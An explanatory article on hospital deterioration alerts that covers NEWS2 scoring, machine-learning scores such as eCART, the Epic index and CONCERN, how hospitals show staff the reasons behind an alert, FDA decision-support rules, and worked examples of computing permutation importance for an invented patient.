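# Explaining why a deterioration alert fired: permutation importance and other feature rankings shown to ward staff

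## Early-warning alerts and the question of why one fired

A deterioration alert tells hospital staff that a patient is likely, by a computed estimate, to become seriously worse within hours or a day. The patient is usually on a general ward, where observation can be sparse. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017), the response chart for Britain's standard early-warning score, nurses need to take vital signs only every 12 hours if a patient's readings are all normal. Many hospitals now compute these estimates with machine-learning models, and many of the resulting alerts include a short list of the inputs said to have driven them, for instance breathing rate, then oxygen, then age. The list is meant to help staff judge the alert and decide what to do. Whether it does depends partly on how a program computes it and partly on what nurses and doctors want to know when they ask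 why an alert fired.

In most of this research, deterioration means transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death, all of which hospital records capture. These events are uncommon. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Edelson, Churpek and colleagues studied 362,926 admissions to seven hospitals in the north-eastern United States, and in 4.6% of them the patient went from a ward to intensive care or died on the ward. Warning signs commonly appear hours beforehand, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026), and many hospitals have set up rapid response systems to use that time. One part of the system detects patients at risk, and the other, typically a rapid response team with critical-care skills, goes to the bedside. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model* (2023), Byrd,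 Southwell and colleagues cite an estimate that links failure to recognise deterioration, or to act on it, with 15% of avoidable hospital deaths. Early-warning scores are used to detect patients at risk. Each score is a number, computed from vital signs and other data, that estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate.

### Points on a chart and models fitted to records

A nurse can calculate the second version of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) without a computer. The nurse takes six measurements, gives each 0 to 3 points according to how far it is from a normal range, and adds up the points, with 2 more if the patient needs extra oxygen (Royal College of Physicians, *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2*, 2017). The example here is an invented patient, a 71-year-old woman on the third day after a hip operation.

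| Input | Range that scores 0 | Her reading | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 12–20 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | none | yes | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 118 | 0 |
| Pulse (per minute) | 51–90 | 96 | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 37.6 | 0 |
| Total | | | 6 |

A patient with a total score of 5 or more needs an urgent review by a clinician, and one with 7 or more needs an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills. Because her score is 6, nurses must also now repeat the measurements at least hourly.

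Anyone can read from the chart exactly why a score of this kind triggered an alert: 2 points for breathing rate, 1 for saturation, 2 for the oxygen and 1 for pulse. But the simplicity that makes the score clear also makes it rather crude. The college's working group reviewed the weights in older scores and adjusted them by clinical opinion. It left age out because it was not convinced that an arbitrary weighting was necessary. *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*, a review of 24 studies by Muralitharan, Nelson and colleagues (2021), identifies two further limits of points-based scores. These scores ignore trends, so a patient who is getting worse can score the same as one who is recovering. They also add each measurement separately, although a fast pulse may mean something different in a patient with a fever.

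A machine-learning score replaces the committee's points with a rule that a computer fits to past records. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) describe one such score, eCARTv5, in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. The team divided 901,491 admissions into eight-hour blocks and fitted a model to predict, from the data at the start of each block, whether the patient would die or go to intensive care before it ended. The model's 97 inputs include laboratory results, the time of day, nurses' assessments and summaries of the recent past, such as the highest breathing rate in the previous 24 hours. Its algorithm, gradient-boosted trees, builds a long series of small decision trees, each a set of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Together, the trees yield a risk, which the software rescales to a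 number from 0 to 100 and recalculates whenever a new observation enters the record.

eCARTv5 was more accurate than the original NEWS at 21 hospitals that had supplied no training data. Churpek and colleagues measured an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.834 for eCARTv5 and 0.766 for NEWS. This common measure of accuracy is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen case of deterioration above a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

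The NEWS2 chart gives a breathing rate of 22 two points for every patient, but in a model made of decision trees, the effect of that rate on the score depends on the patient's other values. Some learned scores are simpler. A logistic regression, for example, converts a weighted sum into a probability, and the terms of the sum are nearly as readable as the chart. More complex models have no ready-made breakdown, so a program has to construct one afterwards. The list of reasons beside an alert is one of these constructed breakdowns.

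### The path of one alert

*Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes the alert used at Stanford Hospital in California. Suppose the woman with the new hip is a patient there. A nurse enters her vital signs in the electronic record. Every 15 minutes, a logistic regression supplied by the record's vendor uses the latest available values of 31 measures to recompute a score between 0 and 100 for each inpatient. Her score rises from 58 to 66, crossing the hospital's threshold of 65. A flag appears beside her name in the patient list, a banner appears at the top of her chart, and her clinicians receive a message on their mobile devices.

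The designers left the score out of the message. The model's area under the curve was only 0.70 when they tested it on 6,232 local admissions, and they did not want staff to treat a score of 80 as meaningfully worse than a score of 70. The message instead states that patients above the threshold have a 1 in 5 chance of needing the rapid response team or intensive care in the next 6 to 18 hours.

After the alert fires, a clinician goes to the bedside and judges whether it is accurate and relevant. The nurse and physician then meet briefly, work through a checklist and record what they decided. The alert required no specific clinical action, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024), a study of the same alert in use. Other hospitals have removed some of these steps. *Artificial intelligence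 (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study of a system whose alerts activate the rapid response team automatically.

The model works from the patient's record, which can lag behind the patient's condition. When no new value exists, eCARTv5 carries the last one forward, with a 24-hour limit for blood gases and lactate because their levels change fast. The top input in an alert's list of reasons may therefore be hours old.

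### Sensitivity, precision and false alarms

Suppose a ward admits 100 patients in a month, 5 of whom deteriorate. The alert fires for 16 patients, including 4 of those 5. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it catches, is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct (clinical papers call it positive predictive value), is 4 out of 16, or 25%. The other 12 alerts are false alarms. They affect only about one in eight of the patients who stayed well, but they outnumber true alerts three to one because far more patients stay well than deteriorate. If the hospital raises the threshold, the alert might fire for 6 patients, 3 of them correctly. Precision would double to 50%, but the alert would miss two deteriorating patients instead of one.

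Real figures are worse. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, a NEWS threshold of 5 would have flagged 115,301 admissions, nearly a third of the total, including 14,055 of the 16,693 that ended in deterioration. That is a sensitivity of 84% and a precision of about 12%, or seven false alarms for each true one. At a comparable threshold, eCARTv5 would have flagged 73,761 admissions, including 13,989 that ended in deterioration, for a precision of about 19%. Results are worse when each reading is judged separately, because a high reading then counts as right only if the event follows within 24 hours. By that measure, both scores caught about 52% of events, with a precision of 9.5% for NEWS and 17.3% for eCARTv5. Edelson and Churpek earn royalties from a patent on eCART, so the margin between the two scores should be treated with some caution, but the burden of false alarms was heavy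 for all six scores in the study.

A nurse who receives one of these alerts should therefore expect, before seeing the patient, that it is probably wrong. Checking takes time from other patients, but a habit of not checking defeats the purpose of the alerts. Some hospitals screen alerts before passing them on. *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* (2026) describes a programme in which technicians at a central desk reviewed alerts from wearable sensors and dismissed about half of them before they reached a nurse.

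A reason list is most useful when staff must decide whether an alert is false. Edelson and colleagues mention that false alarms can come from patients whose readings are always abnormal, such as those with long-standing atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) or end-stage kidney disease. If the list for such a patient contains pulse and little else, a nurse who knows the history has grounds to discount the alert. If the list shows a breathing rate of 40 but the patient is chatting comfortably, someone probably entered the rate incorrectly. The list and the alert both add much less when a patient is plainly in trouble. Edelson and colleagues concede that it is unknown how many of the deteriorations these scores catch had already been noticed by clinicians.

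### Three things "why" can mean

Suppose the woman's alert arrives with the list "breathing rate, extra oxygen, pulse", and her nurse asks why it fired. The nurse may be asking about the model, and want to know which of the patient's values pushed the number past 65. The nurse may also be asking what illness is making her breathe fast, or what staff should do now.

An importance list describes only the model. Her three inputs would look much the same if she had a chest infection, a blood clot in the lung, or a heart struggling with too much intravenous fluid. These are usually treated with antibiotics, an anticoagulant, and a diuretic to remove the fluid, respectively. Computing the list more carefully would not separate them, because the model was trained to predict events such as intensive care transfer and death, not to diagnose patients or compare treatments. Even the simplest score has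 this limitation. The reference site GPnotebook warns that a high NEWS "does not provide a diagnosis", even though every point in it is traceable.

Clinicians often want the diagnosis and the plan, and Stanford's checklist reflects this. Its first item is to agree on the anticipated reason for the patient's deterioration, and later items cover changes to care and what to do if the patient gets worse. The bedside team supplies all of these. Choosing a treatment is also a different modelling problem, and Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) developed separate machine-learning models for it in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*.

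Confusing the question about the model with the question about treatment can do harm. Some patients with chronic lung disease retain carbon dioxide, and too much oxygen can make the retention rapidly worse, so doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of 88–92% in these patients. The original NEWS gave 3 points for a saturation in most of that range. Low saturation correctly explained why the score was high, but giving more oxygen to lower the score could have harmed the patient. Clinicians worried that staff would do this, so the Royal College of Physicians added a second saturation scale for these patients in NEWS2.

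The list can still help with diagnosis. An experienced nurse who sees breathing rate and oxygen on it can focus on the chest rather than, say, a bleeding wound. Blythe, Parsons and colleagues (2022), in *A scoping review of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, recommend that future alert projects bring the model's features into the decision process. This is a proposal for designers to try, and clinicians still have to infer the illness from the model's inputs.

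### One patient or many

An explanation of a model can be global, describing how the model behaves over many patients, or local, describing why it gave one patient a particular score at a particular moment.

Churpek and colleagues published a global explanation of eCARTv5, ranking its inputs by how much the trees' splits on each one improved the model, averaged over all the trees. The highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours came first, followed by the concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving, the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours, and heart rate. Edelson and colleagues, an overlapping group, name supplemental oxygen as the most heavily weighted input in the same score, so the top ranking is evidently open to question. Rankings like this are useful to people who build, buy or audit a model. A hospital would want to know, for example, if the time of day mattered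 more than blood pressure.

Permutation importance is a global measure of how much shuffling one input's values among many patients lowers a model's accuracy across those patients. Its local counterpart, the single-patient permutation effect, is the average change in one patient's predicted risk from replacing one of that patient's values with values from other patients.

The two kinds of explanation can disagree and both be correct. Doctors tend to order a lactate test only for patients who already look ill, so most patients have no recent result and lactate may rank low across a whole hospital. It could still account for most of the alert for a patient whose lactate is very high. A global ranking printed beside every alert would put breathing rate at the top even for a man who is breathing normally and whose blood pressure has just fallen to 84.

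## What ward staff are shown with an alert

Each hospital has to decide who will see a model's score, on which screen, and how much of the calculation to show with it. Hospitals that use the same model can make very different choices. Epic Systems, whose electronic records software many American hospitals use, includes a score called the Epic Deterioration Index. Staff at Stanford can look up the contribution of every input to this score, while the rapid response team at a hospital system in New Jersey gets a single reason in a text message.

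### One index at three hospital systems

The score of 66 for the woman with the new hip came from the Epic index. *Using AI and Collaborative Workflows to Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration* (2023), a case study Stanford Medicine entered for an award, describes a tool that shows users the relative contribution of each of the model's 31 measures. Her nurse might see that breathing rate accounted for a third of the score and extra oxygen for a quarter, while many other measures each contributed very little. Stanford's team thought the breakdown could help nurses and doctors agree on how much danger a patient was in.

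The mobile alert goes to the patient's assigned nurse and to the residents or interns (doctors in training) who are looking after the patient or covering for a colleague. Its text lists no inputs, so anyone who wants the reasons for the alert has to look them up in the record.

Houston Methodist's *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021), a training sheet, describes two places where physicians at the Texas hospital system can find the same index. One is a column in the patient list, which each physician has to add by hand. The other is an overview report in the patient's chart, which highlights the score and its contributing factors. The sheet does not give the number of factors in the report. It describes the index as having 16 variables, while Stanford counts 31 measures. The two hospitals may group related measures differently or have different versions of the index.

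RWJBarnabas Health, which runs 12 hospitals in New Jersey, gives only one reason for each alert. Its system sorts Epic's scores into green (0 to 30), yellow (31 to 59) and red (60 or higher), according to the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review. A red score triggers a text message to the rapid response team's mobile phones with the primary reason for the alert. The committee that designed the system chose not to message the bedside nurse or the attending doctor because it wanted to limit their administrative work and avoid delays.

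The woman's score of 66 would therefore be a red alert in New Jersey, and the people reading it would probably never have met her. A single reason gives them somewhere to start, but it can leave out something important. Her breathing rate and her extra oxygen tied at 2 points each on the NEWS2 chart, so a message with room for one reason would have to omit the other. A responder who read only "breathing rate" would not know that she was breathing fast despite the oxygen, which is more worrying than fast breathing alone.

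### Stanford's change of wording

Stanford at first showed clinicians only the model's predictions. Clinicians, especially physicians, often responded that they already knew what the model predicted. Stanford Medicine accepts that this was often true, but the team also found that doctors who knew about the risk often failed to carry out the tasks that should have followed. The team therefore rewrote the alert to explain what the prediction meant and what staff had to do about it.

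The new message names the patient, gives her risk as more than 20%, and then reads "Connect with the charge nurse and primary team as soon as possible". Staff must also complete some documentation. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, joins the patient's nurse for the bedside check. The nurses and doctors must confer within two hours, in person or by phone.

The 20% figure comes from Stanford's own test of the index, in which the chosen threshold had 20% precision and 20% sensitivity. The team asked a focus group of clinicians whether they would want such an alert. Most said yes, while acknowledging that it would miss four out of five patients who deteriorated. An alert with that sensitivity could not replace the existing checks on patients. Stanford used it to get nurses and doctors to talk about the patients it flagged, whether or not they agreed with the model.

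A nurse who reads this message learns how likely the patient is to deteriorate and what to do next, but not which inputs raised the score. The designers evidently judged that staff needed an agreed next step more than reasons. They based that judgement on experience, not a test. The case study does not compare the old wording with the new, and Stanford introduced the new wording along with the meetings, so the effect of the wording alone is unknown.

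### A score, its trend and the odds

*eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite (“eCART”)* (2024), a page from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, includes the summary that eCART's maker, AgileMD, gave American regulators when it applied to sell the product. According to that summary, ward nurses, physicians and other clinicians see a score from 0 to 100 in the electronic record, with colours marking moderate risk from 93 and high risk from 97. Beside it they see the odds that a patient with that score will deteriorate in the next 24 hours.

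The odds matter because the score is easy to misread as a percentage chance of deterioration. AgileMD scales the score by specificity, the share of cases without deterioration that fall below a given threshold. A score of 93 means that roughly 93% of the readings that did not precede a deterioration were lower. The chance of deterioration at that score is far below 93%.

According to the entry for AgileMD's *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite* in a public registry of health AI products, clinicians review the score, its trend and "contextual information", which the entry does not define. The regulatory summary's description of the output mentions no list of the inputs behind a patient's score, and the ranking of inputs that Churpek and colleagues published for eCART is global, covering patients as a whole. A nurse can see at a glance from the trend whether a patient is getting worse or has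 been at the same level for days, but she has to go back to the chart to find out which measurement changed.

### Reasons drawn from nurses' own behaviour

The CONCERN score (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) has the most elaborate display of these systems. Unlike most scores, which rely heavily on the patient's physiology, it relies heavily on process variables, which record what staff did. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti et al., 2025) gives the example of a nurse who checks a patient's vital signs every two hours when the ward requires it only every six. Another nurse might hold back a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is near 60 instead of the usual 90. Both actions suggest that a nurse is worried, perhaps before any reading is clearly abnormal.

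Every hour, the software processes the past 24 hours of records and gives each patient a green, yellow or red icon. Every nurse and prescriber on the patient's team can see the icon in the patient list, the first screen after login, and it does not interrupt anyone's work. Double-clicking the icon opens a second screen with the factors that determined the score, a trend line of up to 72 hours, and a scale that compares the patient with others in the hospital. Each factor groups several of the model's inputs. For example, "Vital sign frequency" covers the measurement pattern of every vital sign, and clicking it shows the underlying data. Rossetti and colleagues do not say how many factors the screen lists.

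This explanation is rather circular for the nurse who has been making the extra checks, because her own checks are the reason given for the patient's risk. A doctor who has not been at the bedside may learn more from it. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) note that nurses act on subtle signs, while prescribers expect to see a change in physiology. They suggest that showing the factors may convey the nurses' concern to prescribers and lead to earlier treatment. Their trial found lower mortality with CONCERN but did not test that suggestion. It compared wards that had the whole display with wards that had none, so it cannot separate the effect of the factors from that of the coloured icon.

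A small simulation offers some evidence of how nurses use the second screen. Kang, Rossetti and colleagues (2024), in *Designing and testing clinical simulations of an early warning system*, gave 17 nurses a prototype and a mock patient over six sessions. The patient's icon turned from green to yellow while her vital signs stayed normal, and she told the nurse that something was wrong. When the researchers asked what was happening to her, nurses in five sessions pointed to her complaint. The recorded answer drew on the breakdown of the score in only one session. Those nurses saw that staff were taking her vital signs more often and correctly concluded that a nurse had stepped up surveillance. With so few participants, the study shows only that nurses can understand the breakdown and can reach a similar level of concern without mentioning it.

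Staff need some preparation to read such a factor correctly, because they could easily think "vital sign frequency" describes the patient's pulse or breathing. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (2021), describes plans for about 30 minutes of training for nurses and physicians, along with posters and pocket cards.

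### Phrases from the clinical notes

In *Explaining alerts from a pediatric risk prediction model using clinical text* (2025), researchers in Wisconsin tried to use clinicians' notes to explain alerts from pCART, a model that identifies children at risk of deterioration. They used the records of 39,406 admissions to a children's hospital that uses pCART. They trained a transformer, a neural network suited to text, to predict whether pCART had flagged a child, using only the notes from the 12 hours before each pCART score. They then used the network's attention weights, which indicate how heavily it drew on each part of the text, to highlight the phrases most important to an at-risk prediction, such as "rapid breathing", "distension" and "grunting", a sound that infants make when they struggle to breathe.

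A phrase like "grunting" describes a child's condition more vividly than a breathing rate, and it points towards a cause. But the phrases come from a second model, not from pCART. They show which words in the notes tend to accompany an alert, and they could look convincing even if something else, such as a mistyped blood pressure, had triggered it. The second model matched pCART well but not completely, with an area under the curve of 0.805. Another of the published examples, "fall risk", is a routine entry in nursing notes and explains little about why a child might be deteriorating.

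The researchers reported that the phrases had excellent face validity, meaning they looked clinically sensible. The study was retrospective and did not document any use of the explanations on a ward.

### Which method picks the reasons

| System | Who sees it | Where | Reasons listed | Method behind the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic index, Stanford | Nurses and doctors | Electronic record; the mobile alert has none | All 31 measures | Not stated |
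| Epic index, Houston Methodist | Physicians | Overview report in the chart | "Contributing factors", number not stated | Not stated |
| Epic index, RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | Text message | One | Not stated |
| eCART | Nurses, physicians and other clinicians | Electronic record | None described | Not applicable |
| CONCERN | All nurses and prescribers on the patient's team | Second screen, behind the icon in the patient list | Groups of inputs, number not stated | Not stated |
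| pCART Explainer | No documented ward use | Not applicable | Phrases from notes | Attention weights of a second model |

These accounts do not disclose how any deployed system in the table generates its reasons for an alert. None of them names permutation importance, or its single-patient version, as the method. The only method they name is attention, which is used in the system with no documented ward use.

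The gap matters less for the Epic index than for CONCERN. The Epic index is a logistic regression, so its designers could read each contribution from the terms of the weighted sum. They would still have to choose a baseline, since a breathing rate of 22 contributes a different amount when compared with a healthy adult's rate than with the average inpatient's. CONCERN uses gradient-boosted trees, so its developers needed some procedure for turning the output into factors. Rossetti and colleagues treat the algorithm as intellectual property and do not share it.

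If a hospital doesn't know which method produced the list, it cannot work out when the list is likely to be wrong. Two methods can rank the same patient's inputs differently, particularly when the inputs are correlated, as breathing rate and oxygen often are. A nurse who sees oxygen at the top of a list cannot tell whether another reasonable method would have put it third.

### How common such displays are

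Many alerts give staff less than any of these systems do. *Information displays for automated surveillance algorithms of in-hospital patient deterioration* (Wan, Wright and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies from January 2009 to January 2022. A search of five databases found 14,575 articles, and the 64 that were kept described 61 different displays. Of those displays, 24 were simple alerts, meaning text prompts without any relevant patient data. A nurse who received one would have to open the chart to learn more than that it had fired.

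The review also helps explain why computed reasons were slow to arrive. Although it covered automated algorithms, 48 of the 61 displays used well-accepted, score-based ones, which clinicians generally already understand. Nurses were among the intended users of 47 displays, and 41 displays were for a specific problem, such as sepsis, rather than general deterioration. Wan and colleagues name user trust, algorithm transparency and fit with existing work as the main hurdles for newer models.

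Only 1 of the 10 randomised trials in the review reported a significant effect on its primary outcome. This is discouraging for alert displays as a whole, but it is weak evidence about reason lists because the review counts every kind of display together. The review's search also ended before the CONCERN trial's results were published and before RWJBarnabas began its rollout.

### The American test for an independent review

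Developers in the United States have had both a clinical and a legal motive to show why an alert fired. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that does not legally bind developers or the agency. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January.

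Under the first three criteria, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and may only support a health professional's judgement. The fourth requires the software to let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when making a decision about a patient.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the inputs and describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. They should also give the user relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values. The agency warns against information overload and advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first, which favours a short list over all 31 measures. In one of its examples, a tool that suggests follow-up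 options after a mammogram fails the criterion partly because the clinician cannot see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". Showing those variables would not have been enough, because the developer also does not disclose the tool's inputs or important details of its validation data.

Deterioration alerts fail this criterion no matter how well they are explained. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet it, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's output. The agency also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It says time pressure increases this bias, citing a single 2004 aerospace conference paper. The bias includes following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt came. At Stanford, where four out of five deteriorating patients would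 trigger no alert, failing to act could be the larger danger.

One example in the FDA's guidance is software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings from a patient's record and alerts a clinician to signs of deterioration. The agency classes this software as a device that fails all four criteria, in part because the agency treats hourly readings as a pattern and not as separate measurements. An alert that used only routine, widely spaced vital signs might pass the first criterion, but it would still have to pass the other three. The FDA's example of an alarm for sepsis or stroke fails on the third and fourth alone.

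The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth in 2026 but did not define how urgent a decision must be to count as time-critical. The FDA's examples suggest a broad reading. For instance, the agency counts software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as support for time-critical decisions. Stanford's alert predicts 6 to 18 hours ahead and prompts staff to confer as soon as possible, so it would be hard to argue that it falls outside the term.

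Showing staff the reasons for an alert therefore cannot exempt a typical deterioration alert from device regulation. The FDA cleared AgileMD's eCART in June 2024. The rules for its class of device, which Innolitics reproduces, require the maker to assess the risk that users will misinterpret the output. The labelling must include guidance on interpretation, the key assumptions of the calculation and the expected performance. The rules do not require a list of the inputs behind an individual patient's score.

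## How permutation importance and its single-patient versions are computed

Hospitals seldom publish the method used to choose the reasons shown on an alert, but the usual candidates all work by changing some of the model's inputs, running the model again and recording how the output changes. They differ in the replacement values they use and in how they treat the other inputs.

A small invented model makes the differences visible. It is a logistic regression with three inputs:

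log-odds = −4 + 0.15 × (breathing rate − 18) + 0.03 × (pulse − 80) + 0.8 if on extra oxygen

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and the risk is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds)). A patient who breathes 18 times a minute, has a pulse of 80 and needs no oxygen has log-odds of −4, which is a risk of 0.018. Suppose the woman with the new hip has worsened since her first alert. Her breathing rate is now 28, her pulse is 120, and she is still on oxygen. Her log-odds are −4 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 = −0.5, which is a risk of 0.378.

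### Shuffling one input among many patients

Permutation importance requires a fitted model and the records of patients whose outcomes are known, preferably patients the model did not see in training. To find the importance of breathing rate, a program takes these steps:

1. Run the model on every patient and measure its average error, or loss.
2. Shuffle the breathing rates among the patients, leaving all other inputs in place.
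3. Run the same model again, without refitting it, and measure the loss again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times and average the results.
5. Subtract the original loss from that average.

The table shows one shuffle among four patients. In this example, only Patient A, the woman with the new hip, later deteriorates.

| Patient | Pulse | Extra oxygen | Breathing rate | Risk | Shuffled breathing rate | New risk |
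|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | yes | 28 | 0.378 | 18 | 0.119 |
| B | 80 | no | 18 | 0.018 | 22 | 0.032 |
| C | 100 | no | 16 | 0.024 | 28 | 0.130 |
| D | 90 | yes | 22 | 0.091 | 16 | 0.039 |

The loss is the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 for deterioration and 0 for none. The average loss is 0.099 before the shuffle and 0.199 after it, so the importance of breathing rate for this shuffle is 0.100. Nearly all of the increase comes from patient A. The prediction for D improved slightly because D stayed well and happened to receive a lower breathing rate.

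In symbols, with f for the model, x for a patient's inputs, y for the outcome and L for the loss:

importance of input j = average of L(y, f(x with j shuffled)) − average of L(y, f(x))

The first average runs over patients and shuffles, the second over patients only.

The choice of loss matters a lot when the outcome is rare. Suppose the program counted only wrong yes-or-no answers, with "yes" meaning a risk above 0.5. All four risks are below 0.5 before and after the shuffle, so the model misses patient A and is right about the others both times, and breathing rate would have an importance of zero. The area under the curve, however, falls from 1 to two-thirds, because the shuffle gives patient C a higher risk than patient A.

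The procedure comes from Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001), and the original version counted wrong answers. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each fitted to a random sample of the data. Breiman shuffled one input among the cases left out of each tree's sample, ran those cases through the tree, and reported the percentage rise in the forest's errors. He described the approach as "only a beginning". In one example, the forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling one of those issues tripled the error rate, and a forest given only that issue did about as well as one given all 16.

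In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) extended the idea to any model by shuffling the inputs to the whole model instead of to each tree. They define model reliance as the loss after switching values between patients divided by the original loss, though they note that a difference would also work. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that the loss doubles. The single shuffle above gives 2.0. Fisher and colleagues replace the random shuffle with an average over every possible pairing of one patient's breathing rate with another patient's remaining data. Four patients allow 12 such pairings, and their average loss of 0.193 gives a ratio of 1.95. With thousands of patients, averaging over every pairing is impractical, so a program would use repeated shuffles or a subset of the pairings.

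Some developers instead refit the model without the input and compare the two losses, which shows whether other inputs could replace it. As Fisher and colleagues point out, this comparison involves two models and does not measure how much either one relies on the input. A hospital that already runs an alert would want to know how much its current model relies on the input.

### Why the result cannot explain one alert

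In *Interpretable prediction of 3-year all-cause mortality in patients with chronic heart failure*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) fitted a random forest to the records of 626 patients and shuffled each input. The number of past hospital admissions ranked first, with an importance of 0.116, meaning accuracy fell by roughly 12 percentage points. Age followed at 0.034. For 13 of the 15 inputs ranked sixth to twentieth, the reported spread was larger than the importance, so the order of those inputs is close to arbitrary.

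The importance figure also doesn't show whether a higher value of the feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. In a separate analysis by Xu and colleagues, predicted survival fell as the number of admissions rose towards four, then improved beyond that. A reader who saw only "number of hospitalizations, 0.116" might assume that more admissions always meant more danger.

A permutation ranking describes one model, and an equally good model may rank the inputs differently. *An efficient machine learning framework to identify important clinical features* (Zou, Zou and Cai, 2023) used permutation, with 100 shuffles, to look for signs of a blood clot in the lung among 758 patients with worsening asthma. Its neural network and random forest were almost equally accurate, with areas under the curve of 0.774 and 0.775. Both relied on a history of such clots. The network's other significant inputs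 were long-term use of the steroid prednisone and past clots in the deep veins, and the forest's only other one was high blood lipids. The test set had only 65 patients, so the comparison of accuracy is rough. Fisher and colleagues treat such differences between models as normal and propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on an input among all models that predict nearly as well as the best.

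The first of two further obstacles to explaining a single alert is that permutation importance is averaged over many patients. In *Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Hospitals*, Jalali, Tang and colleagues (2021) built models of unplanned transfer to intensive care from about 200,000 admissions to three hospitals, and age ranked first in all three models. They computed importance from the trees' splits and from Shapley values, not by shuffling, but these rankings have the same limitation. If a patient had no alert this morning and has one this evening, a change in her age can't be the reason.

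The other obstacle is that permutation importance is a change in error, which nobody can compute until the outcome is known, and the woman's outcome is still unknown when her alert fires. Random forests offer a partial solution for past patients by counting the trees that misclassify one person. If 10% of the trees misclassify a past patient, and 35% do after the program shuffles pulse, then pulse has a local importance of 25 percentage points for that patient. This figure is specific to the patient, but it requires the outcome, so it isn't available when an alert fires.

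### Replacing one patient's value

The single-patient permutation effect needs no outcome, because it measures a change in predicted risk and not in error. The patient's other inputs keep their own values:

effect of input j = f(x) − average of f(x with j taken from another patient)

The effect is positive if the patient's own value gives her a higher predicted risk than other people's values would, and negative if it gives her a lower one.

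Suppose the program draws on three other patients, who breathe 14, 18 and 22 times a minute. Substituting their rates for the woman's 28, with her pulse and oxygen unchanged, gives risks of 0.069, 0.119 and 0.198. The average is 0.129, so the effect of her breathing rate is 0.378 − 0.129 = 0.249. A simpler version uses one typical value for each input. Replacing her 28 with the ward's typical 18 lowers her risk to 0.119, an effect of 0.258. The two results differ because the risk at an average breathing rate differs from the average risk over several breathing rates.

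The rest of the example uses the simpler version, with a typical patient who has a breathing rate of 18, a pulse of 80 and no extra oxygen. Resetting her pulse alone to 80 lowers the risk by 0.223, and resetting oxygen alone lowers it by 0.163. The list beside her alert would show breathing rate first, then pulse, then extra oxygen.

For a logistic regression, an even shorter method is to multiply each coefficient by the difference between the patient's value and the typical value. This gives 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 for breathing rate, 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 for pulse, and 0.8 for oxygen. Because the model adds these terms, each contribution is the same whatever the other inputs are, and the three sum to 3.5, the gap between her log-odds of −0.5 and the typical patient's −4. The drawback is that the contributions are in log-odds, and few nurses could use the fact that a patient's pulse added 1.2 to hers.

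### Why the effects add up to too much

When measured as risk, the three effects no longer add up to the difference between her risk and the typical patient's. They sum to 0.645 (0.258 + 0.223 + 0.163, added before rounding), but the difference is only 0.360. A screen that showed each effect as a share of her total risk would display 68%, 59% and 43%.

This happens because the curve that converts log-odds into risk is almost flat when the risk is near zero and becomes steeper as the risk approaches one half. Adding 1.5 to the typical patient's log-odds raises the risk by 0.058. Subtracting 1.5 from the woman's log-odds lowers her risk by 0.258, because her fast pulse and need for oxygen have already moved her to the steep part of the curve. Each reset starts from that part of the curve, with the other two inputs still abnormal, so it removes risk that depended on a combination of inputs.

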